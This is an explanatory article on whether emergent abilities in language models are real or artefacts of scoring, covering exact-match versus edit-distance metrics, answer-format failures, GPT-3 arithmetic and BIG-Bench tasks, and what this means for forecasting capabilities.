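# Exact-match scoring, learning the answer format, and apparent emergent abilities in language models

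## How a test score can jump when the skill does not

Large language models are neural networks that produce text. As developers trained larger versions of the same basic kind of network, performance on most measures improved steadily. On some tests, however, every small model scored zero or no better than guessing, while a larger one scored far above that. Researchers call the abilities behind such results emergent. Since 2023, they have disputed whether the models change as suddenly as their scores do, and much of the dispute is about how a model's output is scored.

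### From text to score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, often the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its computations, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of writing. The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, is a penalty that grows as the probability given to those tokens falls. A model with only this training is a base model. Chatbots get further training to follow instructions, but a base model continues the text it is given, so it may well follow an exam question with another exam question instead of an answer.

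The scale of a training run can mean the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the training compute, which researchers count in FLOPs (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). The three usually rise together.

Researchers test a base model by writing the task into the text that it continues. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller versions. Few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 solved examples followed by a new question, one-shot prompts held one example, and zero-shot prompts held only an instruction. The model's parameters stayed fixed in all three settings. Examples show the model both the task and what an answer should look like. A single example raised GPT-3's translation scores by an average of more than 7 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference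 translation. One pair of sentences is very unlikely to have taught the model a language such as French, so it probably showed the model what was wanted.

The simplest scoring rule, exact match, gives 1 if the output string equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Brown and colleagues scored arithmetic this way using 2,000 random problems of each type.

Multiple-choice tests can be scored without the model writing anything. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents MMLU, a test of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The questions came from practice exams and other free material. To test GPT-3, Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:", compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and took the most probable as the model's choice. Guessing would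 score about 25%.

Scoring models that write out their reasoning requires a third method, answer extraction, in which a program searches the text for the final answer. The rules are more arbitrary than a reader would guess from the resulting percentages. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for running small models as agents, the program takes the first option letter it finds in the final answer, so a reply of "not A but C" would count as A. If it finds no letter, it compares the reply with the wording of the options. The extraction code in *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice testing, searches for the phrase "answer is", then tries looser patterns, and picks an option at random if nothing matches.

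### The 2022 definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. According to the paper, this means nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays at chance level up to some threshold, the point of emergence, and then rises well above chance.

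Wei and colleagues listed thresholds for about two dozen abilities. They put the threshold for three-digit addition and subtraction in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, or 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs of training compute. For MMLU, they put it at 175 billion parameters in GPT-3, and at 70 billion and 280 billion in DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher, respectively. The Chinchilla and Gopher thresholds differ fourfold in parameters but are about the same in training compute, roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOPs.

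GPT-3's MMLU results show the typical pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues measured scores of 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0% for the versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and 43.9% for the one with 175 billion. There was no version between the last two, so we can't tell from these results whether the score rose suddenly or gradually.

Wei and colleagues stressed that the threshold at which a score rises above chance is not fixed. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion stayed near chance, Google's later PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found something similar on MMLU. UnifiedQA, a model of 11 billion parameters with extra training on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% and beat the largest GPT-3. This result is suggestive, but the comparison is not clean. The extra training may have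 taught UnifiedQA facts as well as the habit of answering questions, and it was scored differently, by matching its written output against the text of the options.

The definition is still current. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it almost unchanged, and adds that the suddenness is contested.

### Three sources of a jump

A smooth improvement can look abrupt because of the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 0.7 per token the figure is 17%, and at 0.9 it is 59%. The exact-match score rises almost twentyfold even though the probability per token less than doubles. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this effect central to their argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that emergence is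 mostly an artefact of measurement. Wei and colleagues had already raised this explanation but thought it incomplete, since jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. But picking the most probable option also applies a threshold. If the probability of the right option rises from just below that of the leading wrong option to just above it, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1.

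A score can also jump because a model starts to answer in the form that the test requires. In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) gave models that read both images and text 1,777 filled-in government forms, each with a template (a schema) for the fields to extract. Many small models returned the template itself, or wrapped correct values in pieces of it, and scored zero on those documents. In the InternVL3.5 family, the score rose from 28.2% at 1 billion parameters to 85.6% at 2 billion. Most of this 57-point jump, which looks like emergence, came from answering in the required format. The smaller model was already right 72.7% of the time on the documents where it produced valid output.

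Finally, the skill itself may appear abruptly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes training runs in which the loss declines smoothly while an ability appears suddenly. Its main example is the induction head, a small mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. A more lenient scoring rule or answer format would not make that kind of change gradual.

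These explanations are compatible. A family of models could learn the answer format at one size and the skill at another, and a strict scoring rule could make the score rise more sharply at both sizes.

### Separating form from accuracy

A little algebra separates the effect of format from the rest. Let f be the share of answers in the required form, a the accuracy of those answers, and g the average score of all the others. Then

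score = f·a + (1 − f)·g

Under exact match, g is 0. If the evaluator forces a choice or fills in missing answers at random, g is about chance, which is 25% with four options.

In a hypothetical family of models, a is 0.6 at every size and g is 0. The smallest model formats 2% of its answers correctly and the largest 95%, so the score rises from 1.2% to 57%, even though correctly formatted answers are equally accurate at every size. If the evaluator replaces each malformed answer with a random letter, g becomes 0.25 and the score rises from 25.7% to 58.3%. This curve has the same shape as the published MMLU graphs, flat at chance and then rising, so we cannot tell from the shape alone which quantity changed.

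In *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, Do, Nguyen Ngoc and colleagues (2024) published this formula with g set to zero. They rearranged it to estimate what a model would score if form did not matter, dividing the score by the share of well-formed answers. For the smallest model in the invented family, this gives 1.2% / 0.02 = 60%, which is correct. On a test of 100 questions, however, the estimate would be based on only two well-formed answers. Do and colleagues derived a minimum share below which the estimate is unreliable, and about a fifth of their own results fell below it.

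Even with a large sample, *a* may differ from the model's overall skill, because it measures accuracy only on replies in the right format, and the questions where the model failed the format may be harder or easier. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) scored ten open models by a strict rule, which required a reply to begin with the expected answer, and also had a GPT-based judge mark the same replies for meaning. Across their English tests, Mistral 7B scored 17% by the strict rule and 63% by the judge, with 73% of its replies in the wrong format. Dividing 17% by the remaining 27% gives about 63%, so the correction works almost perfectly here. It works less well on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where the strict score was 4.8% and 91% of replies were in the wrong format. Those figures imply that somewhat more than half of the well-formed replies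 were correct, while the judge gave the model 67.8% overall. Judges make mistakes too, and this one was unreliable on one of the other tests, but a gap this large is a reason not to treat *a* as the model's skill.

Changing the format gives better evidence than dividing by f. Barzelay and colleagues traced most of the malformed output to a section of reusable definitions in their templates, and rewrote the affected templates without it. On those documents, the 1-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 rose from 22.3% to 73.9%, and the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 27.4% to 91.8%. So the models could read the forms they had been failing on. Fine-tuning on extraction tasks also helped, raising another 2-billion-parameter model from 9.7% to 90.8%. Barzelay and colleagues conclude that models can learn to produce valid output without being larger. That seems right, though this fine-tuning could also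 have improved the model's reading.

Larger models are not always better at following the answer format, either. In tests by Bhowmik and colleagues in English, the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% under the strict rule, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored only 46%. Their scores from the judge were 91% and 94%. The larger model began its replies in the wrong way about half the time, so a curve of the strict scores would appear to show an ability disappearing as size increased.

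These problems also occur in newer and larger models. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports broken output in 65% of cases for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters and 42% for one with 122 billion, while Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion, followed the required format every time. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), an automatic method for improving the prompt raised Gemma 4's score on one test from 67.7% to 73.8%. When a second model extracted the answers from the failed replies, the gain shrank from 6.1 points to 1.5. The problem is smaller on plain multiple-choice questions, where *ABCD* found about 98% of outputs in the intended form for most of the models it covered.

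Counting malformed replies does not help when the evaluator only compares the probabilities of four letters, because every answer is in the required form. A model that has not learned to connect the letters with the options still scores near 25%. Researchers then have to ask the same question another way, for instance by scoring the text of each option.

### What depends on the answer

Developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they train it, and much of their evidence comes from smaller models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, points out that overall loss is predictable from these results, but sudden transitions break the extrapolation for single abilities. Forecasters still often work from test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one capability scale, found that the best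 models gained about 0.55 units a year, and extended that trend to October 2028.

Sudden emergence is most worrying when the ability is dangerous. Schaeffer and colleagues note that if emergence is real, larger models might acquire such abilities without warning. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a skill that appears suddenly is much harder to contain than one that develops predictably, because nobody has prepared safeguards for it.

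A developer's response to a flat curve should depend on why it is flat. If the scoring rule hides steady progress, a finer measure on the small models can reveal the trend. If format is the obstacle, the danger may already be present. A model that scores 1.2% on a test of hazardous knowledge looks harmless, but with *a* at 0.6, a short fine-tuning run or a user who reads the replies instead of parsing them could be enough to bring the knowledge out. If the skill does arrive at once, neither a finer measure nor working around the format gives any warning, and forecasters need another signal, such as the changes inside the network that *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* uses to predict when induction heads will form.

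## GPT-3 and multi-digit arithmetic

Arithmetic produced one of the clearest jumps in GPT-3's test results. With solved examples in the prompt, the 6.7-billion-parameter version got 12% of two-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 56%, and the 175-billion version got 100%. On two-digit multiplication, the same versions scored 6%, 7% and 29%. Exact-match scoring gave no credit for a product with three of its four digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues centered their critique of emergence on GPT-3's arithmetic, partly because outsiders could query GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, while several other models with reported emergent abilities were private.

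### From a smooth loss to a steep score

The argument starts from scaling laws, the observation that a model's loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data or compute. For a family of models with N parameters, Schaeffer and colleagues assume a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. The formula is only an illustration, and any smooth decline would work as well.

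For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Turning this around gives the probability p of a correct token:

p = exp(−loss)

As the loss falls smoothly towards 0, p rises smoothly towards 1. Strictly, p is the chance of getting the right token when software draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Software that always takes the most probable token adds a threshold, because it outputs the right token only when that token is the most probable. The paper's graphs include results for both methods.

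If token errors are independent, as in the earlier five-token example, the average score on answers of L tokens is

exact match ≈ p^L

The partial-credit alternative is token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer. If each digit is a token, 4721 is one edit away from 4731, and so is 473. For outputs of the right length, the distance is roughly the number of wrong tokens, which on average is

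edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two measures compare as follows:

| Chance of a correct token, p | Loss per token | Exact match, p^5 | Average wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising p by 0.01 reduces the average number of wrong tokens by 0.05, whatever the starting value of p. But it adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the exact-match score when p is 0.5, and more than 3 points when p is 0.9. A small model's progress is therefore hard to see in its exact-match score, which rises about a tenth as much as a large model's for the same gain in p.

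In a hypothetical family of models, the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, from 1.6 at 1 billion parameters to 0.2 at 1 trillion. Exact match on five tokens rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 13.5% and then 37%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 4.0 to 2.8, 1.6 and then 0.9. Both curves are smooth, but the exact-match curve looks as if an ability was missing in the smaller models and appeared in the larger ones.

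The limited number of test questions makes the early part look even flatter. The test's resolution, the smallest success rate it can detect, is 0.05%, or one correct answer on a set of 2,000 problems, the size OpenAI used. At that resolution, the smallest model in the invented family has about an even chance of scoring exactly zero. Schaeffer and colleagues give low resolution as another cause of apparent emergence, along with the small number of large models available to test.

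### Three predictions about GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues drew three predictions from this account. A partial-credit score should turn the jump into a smooth curve. A larger set of test problems should show that small models occasionally succeed even under exact match. Longer answers should lower exact-match accuracy by a roughly constant factor per token, while edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to length.

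They tested these predictions on the four sizes of GPT-3 and InstructGPT models that OpenAI then offered, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

On both tasks, when the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped abruptly as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved gradually with size, so the difference between the abrupt and gradual curves came entirely from the scoring rule.

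They then went back to exact match and generated more test problems. Every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. The scores rose gradually on a logarithmic scale, as expected, since the logarithm of p^L is −L times the loss. This seems the strongest of the three results, because it keeps exact-match scoring and changes only the amount of test data. The small models, which had appeared to lack the ability, succeeded at a very low rate. Measuring such low rates takes many samples, and in later work on code generation researchers sampled answers to each problem until one was correct.

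Length had about the predicted effect on both measures, but this test may be weaker than it sounds. The sum of two four-digit numbers has at least four digits, so the curves for answers of one to three digits presumably show scores for only the beginning of each answer. If so, only the rate at which exact match fell with length tests the theory. Exact match had to fall, because a model cannot get four digits right without getting the first three right.

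A bigger limitation is that the set of models lacks the 13-billion-parameter version, the size at which Wei and colleagues had placed the emergence of three-digit addition. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next one down, so a smooth line between those two points gives little information about what happens in between. Schaeffer and colleagues had named sparse sampling of large models as a cause of apparent jumps, but it can also hide a real jump.

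Besides GPT-3, the paper covers published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and some small vision networks. In the vision experiments, the researchers deliberately created apparent emergence through their choice of score. They first trained simple networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. They then defined a harsher score, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this share stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the networks grew. In another experiment, larger networks were steadily better at classifying single handwritten characters, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the networks had to classify every image in a sequence correctly. Networks that recognised handwritten digits behaved the same way.

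These experiments prove that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump, but they don't show which published jumps arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claim about this between versions. Their May 2023 preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The final version calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and adds, in a section on limitations, that language models may still have other emergent abilities.

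### Errors that come together

The exact-match formula assumes that token errors are independent, though Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these errors are not. The edit-distance formula does not need this assumption, because the average number of wrong tokens is the same whether or not the errors are independent.

Suppose a model gets 70% of tokens right on five-token answers. If its errors are independent, its exact-match score is 17%. If it instead solves 70% of the problems perfectly and gets every token wrong in the rest, its score is 70%, although it averages 1.5 wrong tokens per answer in both cases. In a family of models whose errors all cluster this way, exact match would rise in step with per-token accuracy, so the scoring rule could not turn gradual progress into a jump. The more errors cluster in the same answers, the less of an apparent jump the scoring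 rule can explain.

GPT-3's original results also show that p depends on the problem. The largest version got 80% of three-digit additions right. With the same accuracy per digit, it would have got about 75% of four-digit additions right, but it got about 25%. Each digit was evidently harder to get right in longer sums.

How a number is split into tokens also affects arithmetic accuracy. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, studied addition in later models such as GPT-4. When numbers were split into groups of three digits from the left, the model always got the first three digits of the answer right on one class of problems, and its errors clustered on the fourth. The number of carries made no clear difference. Because the error rate varied with digit position, a single p for every position cannot describe these results.

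The independence assumption fits one kind of mistake better. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits. They used 100 problems at each length and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini that could run code. Two kinds of error accounted for most of the mistakes. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In a misalignment error, it adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways.

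Errors on close carries looked roughly independent. If a problem has n close carries and the model gets each wrong with probability e, it avoids all of these errors with probability (1 − e)^n, which is Schaeffer and colleagues' formula with a different exponent. Bie and colleagues took problems with exactly 15 close carries and compared the position of the first mistake with the formula's prediction. The match was often close but not exact. Only about one column in five involves a close carry, so the exponent is much smaller than the number of digits.

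A single misalignment, by contrast, can spoil the whole answer. For most models, the edit distances of wrong answers therefore had two peaks, one at low distances from carrying errors and one at high distances from misalignment. Averaging the distances would hide this pattern. Accuracy also did not always fall with length. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because its tokenizer groups digits in threes and leaves no shorter token at the end. So p^L roughly explains why long answers are hard, but L is not simply the number of digits, and some failures have little to do with L.

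### What edit distance rewards

Edit distance also counts every surplus or missing token as an error. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues note that their formula omits these errors because they had no model of how often GPT-3 writes too much or too little. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the true average edit distance.

The omission matters because a model can reduce its edit distance without learning any arithmetic. If the correct answer has four tokens, a ten-token reply is at least six edits away, while a four-token reply is at most four edits away, even if every token is wrong. A model that learns only when to stop therefore improves by at least two edits. On a graph of edit distance, this format acquisition would look like progress in arithmetic.

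The published graphs contain slight evidence that something like this happened. The edit-distance axis ends at 4 for the theoretical curves, which cover answers of up to five tokens, but extends to 6 for GPT-3. A reply of the right length can be at most five edits away from a five-token answer. It therefore seems likely that the smaller models often wrote replies of the wrong length, and that part of their smooth improvement came from learning the format. This inference is based on the axes, which can extend beyond the data. Separate counts of insertions, deletions and replacements would show whether it is correct.

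OpenAI's original results also suggest that answer format affected GPT-3's arithmetic scores. The 13-billion-parameter version got 15% of two-digit additions right with no example in the prompt and 73% with one. As in translation, the example must mostly have shown the model what was wanted. The two examples that Schaeffer and colleagues put in each prompt should have reduced this problem, though perhaps not equally at every model size.

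Newer models also give answers of the wrong length. Bie and colleagues found that some of their models frequently gave answers at least 50% too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

Results on a word-unscrambling task give some indirect support. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, examined this task, on which exact match shows a jump. Edit distance improved steadily among the smaller models and then levelled off, and it correlated only weakly with exact match. Models would produce this pattern if they first learned to write something of about the right length and only later learned to find the right word. Wu and Lo conclude more generally that edit distance is a poor measure of progress on such tasks. It also did a poor job of separating easy questions from hard ones.

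### A smooth curve is not yet a forecast

The metric critique is attractive in practice because it seems to make surprises avoidable. Schaeffer drew this conclusion in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford HAI, at his own university. He said of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

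The experiments on GPT-3 do not establish that the jump in exact-match score could have been predicted. The researchers chose edit distance after the jump was known, and they drew their curve through all four models. To test whether the jump was predictable, they would have had to predict the largest model's exact-match score from the three smaller models.

In a discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, one commenter forcefully objected that such measures were picked for convenience in hindsight, and asked what they had successfully predicted since. Another thought that giving credit for nearly right answers was a natural idea, which researchers might well have had before anyone discussed emergence. He predicted that edit distance and a probability-based score would keep showing gradual progress on most tests. That is a fair answer to the objection, but a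 gradual curve is useful to a forecaster only if it can be used to predict the score of interest.

To forecast an exact-match score, one has to extrapolate the per-token accuracy p and then convert it into a score, and both steps can go wrong. Small errors in p grow in the conversion. Predicting 0.90 when the true value is 0.85 gives a score of 59% instead of 44% on a five-token answer, and 12% instead of 4% on a twenty-token one. Starting from edit distance is harder still, because an average of 1.5 wrong tokens out of five is compatible with a score of 17% or 70%, depending on how the errors cluster.

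The first step of the argument also has a gap, because scaling laws describe average loss over large amounts of text, whereas p concerns the tokens of one kind of answer. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that while average loss falls smoothly, some tasks improve steadily, some level off and some get worse. It predicts accuracy with a neural network that learns from the earlier results of many models, instead of using a fixed formula. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

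Forecasts within a single training run have improved too. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used results from the first 80,000 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. A measure tailored to each task generally predicted accuracy better than overall loss or the amount of training did.

Accuracy is still harder to predict for written answers, such as those in arithmetic. As *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) points out, one established approach predicts accuracy from the probability of the correct option. That works when the model ranks a list of options, but this probability has no obvious equivalent when the model has to write an exact answer. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) argues that when an ability is truly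 emergent, small and large models follow different formulas, so no extrapolation from the small ones will work.

### When only the right answer counts

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei defended the definition he had helped to write. He accepted that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but denied that this makes them unimportant. He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he thought that giving it partial credit does not help test whether a model can add, and that any rule for assigning it would be arbitrary.

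Edit distance illustrates his point about arbitrariness because it does not measure how close two numbers are. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* explains the case for partial credit with 100 + 278, where 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. If each digit is a token, 376 and 978 are both one edit from the correct 378, although one is off by 2 and the other by 600. An answer of 999 is four edits from 1000, although it is off by only 1.

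Exact match may be arbitrary, but it is the right measure for deciding whether to rely on a model's sums. It is a poor measure for predicting whether a slightly larger model will be able to do them. Wei wrote that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact match, but that he had seen no good evidence that one could. He accepted that testing enough model sizes might make any curve smooth, but replied that nobody could predict the rise by extrapolating from the flat part.

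A finer score does not always remove the jump either. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some abilities improve abruptly even on one-step predictions or under continuous metrics. Wu and Lo found a similar pattern in arithmetic. They scored 56 models on a multiple-choice arithmetic test from BIG-Bench by the probability each model gave to the correct option, and performance still rose sharply beyond a threshold. Their test differs from the one in the GPT-3 study because the models chose among options instead of writing digits, but the result is still evidence against the view that the choice of metric fully explains the jump in arithmetic.

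Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, thought that both sides could be right. He compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. Measuring the height shows the steady progress, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, are like a row of hurdles where one failure can ruin the whole attempt, so the sharp curve reflects the task itself as well as the choice of scoring.

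The parts of an arithmetic answer are obvious, so a researcher can count correct digits. Barak argues that for many other tasks, nobody knows how to divide the work into simpler, predictable parts, particularly before anyone has solved them. Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might therefore not show which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

A model that gets each step of a task right with probability 0.99 has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 0.999, that rises to about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that the length of task a model can finish can grow rapidly even as gains in accuracy per step slow. It also found that real models' accuracy per step is not constant and that they may correct their own mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

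The number of steps that matter can also be much smaller than the number of tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text were critical, and how well a model predicted the others had almost no relation to its success on tasks. Every digit of a sum matters, but a model can vary most of the wording in a long written solution without harm, so p^L with L as the total number of tokens would greatly underestimate its chance of success there.

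Barak also described an experiment in which a continuous score of the output would not have revealed gradual progress. He and several co-authors had trained networks to compute parity, which is whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd or even. The error and the loss both dropped abruptly. Only the network's weights on the relevant inputs showed gradual progress, which a researcher can see by inspecting the weights but not by grading the network's answers.

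## Transliteration, word puzzles and other BIG-Bench tasks

Most abilities that researchers have called emergent are less clear-cut than arithmetic. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 crowd-sourced tests, is the largest source of these examples, and both sides of the dispute have used it.

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand according to how scores changed with scale. They labelled 67 emergent and 58 smoothly increasing. On another 45, no model did better than chance, and the last 40 fitted none of these groups, for example because they had too few questions. Two co-authors had to agree on every emergent label, since deciding what counts as near chance takes judgement. Even so, the periodic elements task is on the smoothly increasing list, but an appendix presents it as emergent.

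Relatively few tasks in arithmetic and mathematics were emergent, although Wei and colleagues had expected many. Arithmetic should also have supplied many of the jumps if they came mainly from exact match on long answers. One arithmetic task did jump, but at 1 billion parameters, which was too early for it to be labelled emergent. The share of emergent tasks was highest for analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding.

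### What the models had to write

Three tasks on which models write their own answers matter most here. The questions below are invented, but they have the same form.

| Task | Question | Correct answer | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic transliteration | ðə dɔg slɛpt | the dog slept | BLEU |
| Word unscrambling | lpnaet | planet | Exact match |
| Modified arithmetic | 412 + 235 | 647 | Exact match |

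Phonetic transliteration converts between ordinary spelling and the International Phonetic Alphabet, a set of symbols for speech sounds. *C$^2$LEVA* (2024), a later test suite that reuses the task, covers conversion in both directions and also scores it with BLEU.

The modified arithmetic task covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) lists a "control" version of the multiplication problems, so other versions presumably change the rule, for instance by adding 1 to every result, and require the model to work out the change from the examples.

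OpenAI had tested GPT-3 on its own set of word puzzles, such as turning "criroptuon" into "corruption". Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 solved 15.1% of the puzzles in which only the first and last letters stayed in place. Word unscrambling is still used to test for weaknesses. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) classified it under "Known Failures" in a study of 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

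With two solved examples in the prompt, small models scored close to zero on modified arithmetic, transliteration and word unscrambling. On modified arithmetic, GPT-3's score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists transliteration as emerging with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and unscrambling with the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA.

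### Progress below the floor

Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether the small models were improving while their scores stayed flat. They tested LaMDA, which came in 13 sizes from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, on six tasks they considered emergent for it. Three were the writing tasks above. The other three were classification tasks: judging logical arguments, judging the plausibility of statements about sports, and identifying figures of speech. Models with up to about 27 billion parameters, or 10²² FLOPs of training compute, scored near the floor on all six.

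The researchers then plotted the cross-entropy loss on the reference answers, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer more probability and can be measured without the model writing anything. The loss fell on all six tasks at model sizes where exact match, BLEU and accuracy stayed flat, which is evidence that the small models were improving.

This supports the view that the usual scores hide progress, but on the writing tasks the loss also began to fall faster at the same scale where the score began to rise sharply. In his later reply to critics, Wei described the loss on modified arithmetic as only slightly smoother than the score. For transliteration, he pointed to a large kink in the loss that breaks the earlier trend and would be hard to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the loss behind these jumps in score as following a smooth, predictable power law, but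 transliteration looks like an exception.

However, the elbow depends on few models. Only two versions of LaMDA had more than 29 billion parameters, and they were also trained on far more text. The 29-billion-parameter version was trained on 132 billion tokens, the next largest on 292 billion and the largest on 674 billion. Wei and colleagues plotted the loss against training compute, which reflects both model size and data, but these results cannot separate the effects of the two.

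A model's loss can also fall while all its outputs remain wrong. Suppose the total loss on the correct answer drops from 10 to 5. The chance of sampling that answer rises from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 150. This large improvement would barely show up on a test of a few hundred questions, and a model that always outputs the most probable token might still get every question wrong. The loss measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, even if the model never outputs it, while BLEU and similar metrics score only the output.

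Another weakness of the loss on the classification tasks is that it can fall even when the model knows no more about the answers. Wei and colleagues found that as LaMDA grew, the loss fell on both the correct option and the wrong ones, which they attributed to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. Both losses can fall even when the probabilities of the options add up to 1. For example, if a model knows nothing about a set of two-option questions and puts 99% on one option at random, its average loss is 2.3 on both the correct and the wrong options. If it instead gives every option 50%, both losses fall to 0.7, although it still knows nothing.

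At a certain scale, the two curves separated and accuracy rose. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports a similar pattern on six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden improvement, where the gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen at about the point where accuracy rose sharply. The LaMDA result on logical arguments is weak because the test had only 32 questions, so chance alone could easily move a score by 9 percentage points.

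### Partial credit that still jumps

To test whether exact-match scoring caused the jumps, Wei and colleagues plotted every score that BIG-Bench provided for three writing tasks: modified arithmetic, transliteration and periodic elements. Besides exact match and BLEU, these included several versions of ROUGE, which measures the overlap of words or word sequences with the reference, and BLEURT, in which a neural network rates how close two texts are in meaning. All the scores jumped at the same threshold. Wei and colleagues thus had a second reason, besides the jumps on classification tasks, to think that exact match did not fully explain the jumps.

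They left out word unscrambling and another emergent task, repeat copy logic, because they considered word-level partial credit invalid there. Both tasks test whether a model can manipulate words that are already in the prompt. In word unscrambling, the answer is a single word, so if it is "planet", the guesses "plant" and "banana" both score zero. In repeat copy logic, word-level credit can be too generous. If the instruction is to write "red" three times and then "blue", a model that writes "red blue" gets credit for using correct words even though it has not followed the instruction.

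The objection to single-word answers seems to apply also to two of the tasks they kept. The answer to a sum is one number, and ROUGE compares whole words, so 648 gets no credit for being close to 647. The same is true of periodic elements if its answers are names of single elements, as the task's title suggests. Word overlap is nearly equivalent to exact match on these tasks, so it is not surprising that the curves look alike.

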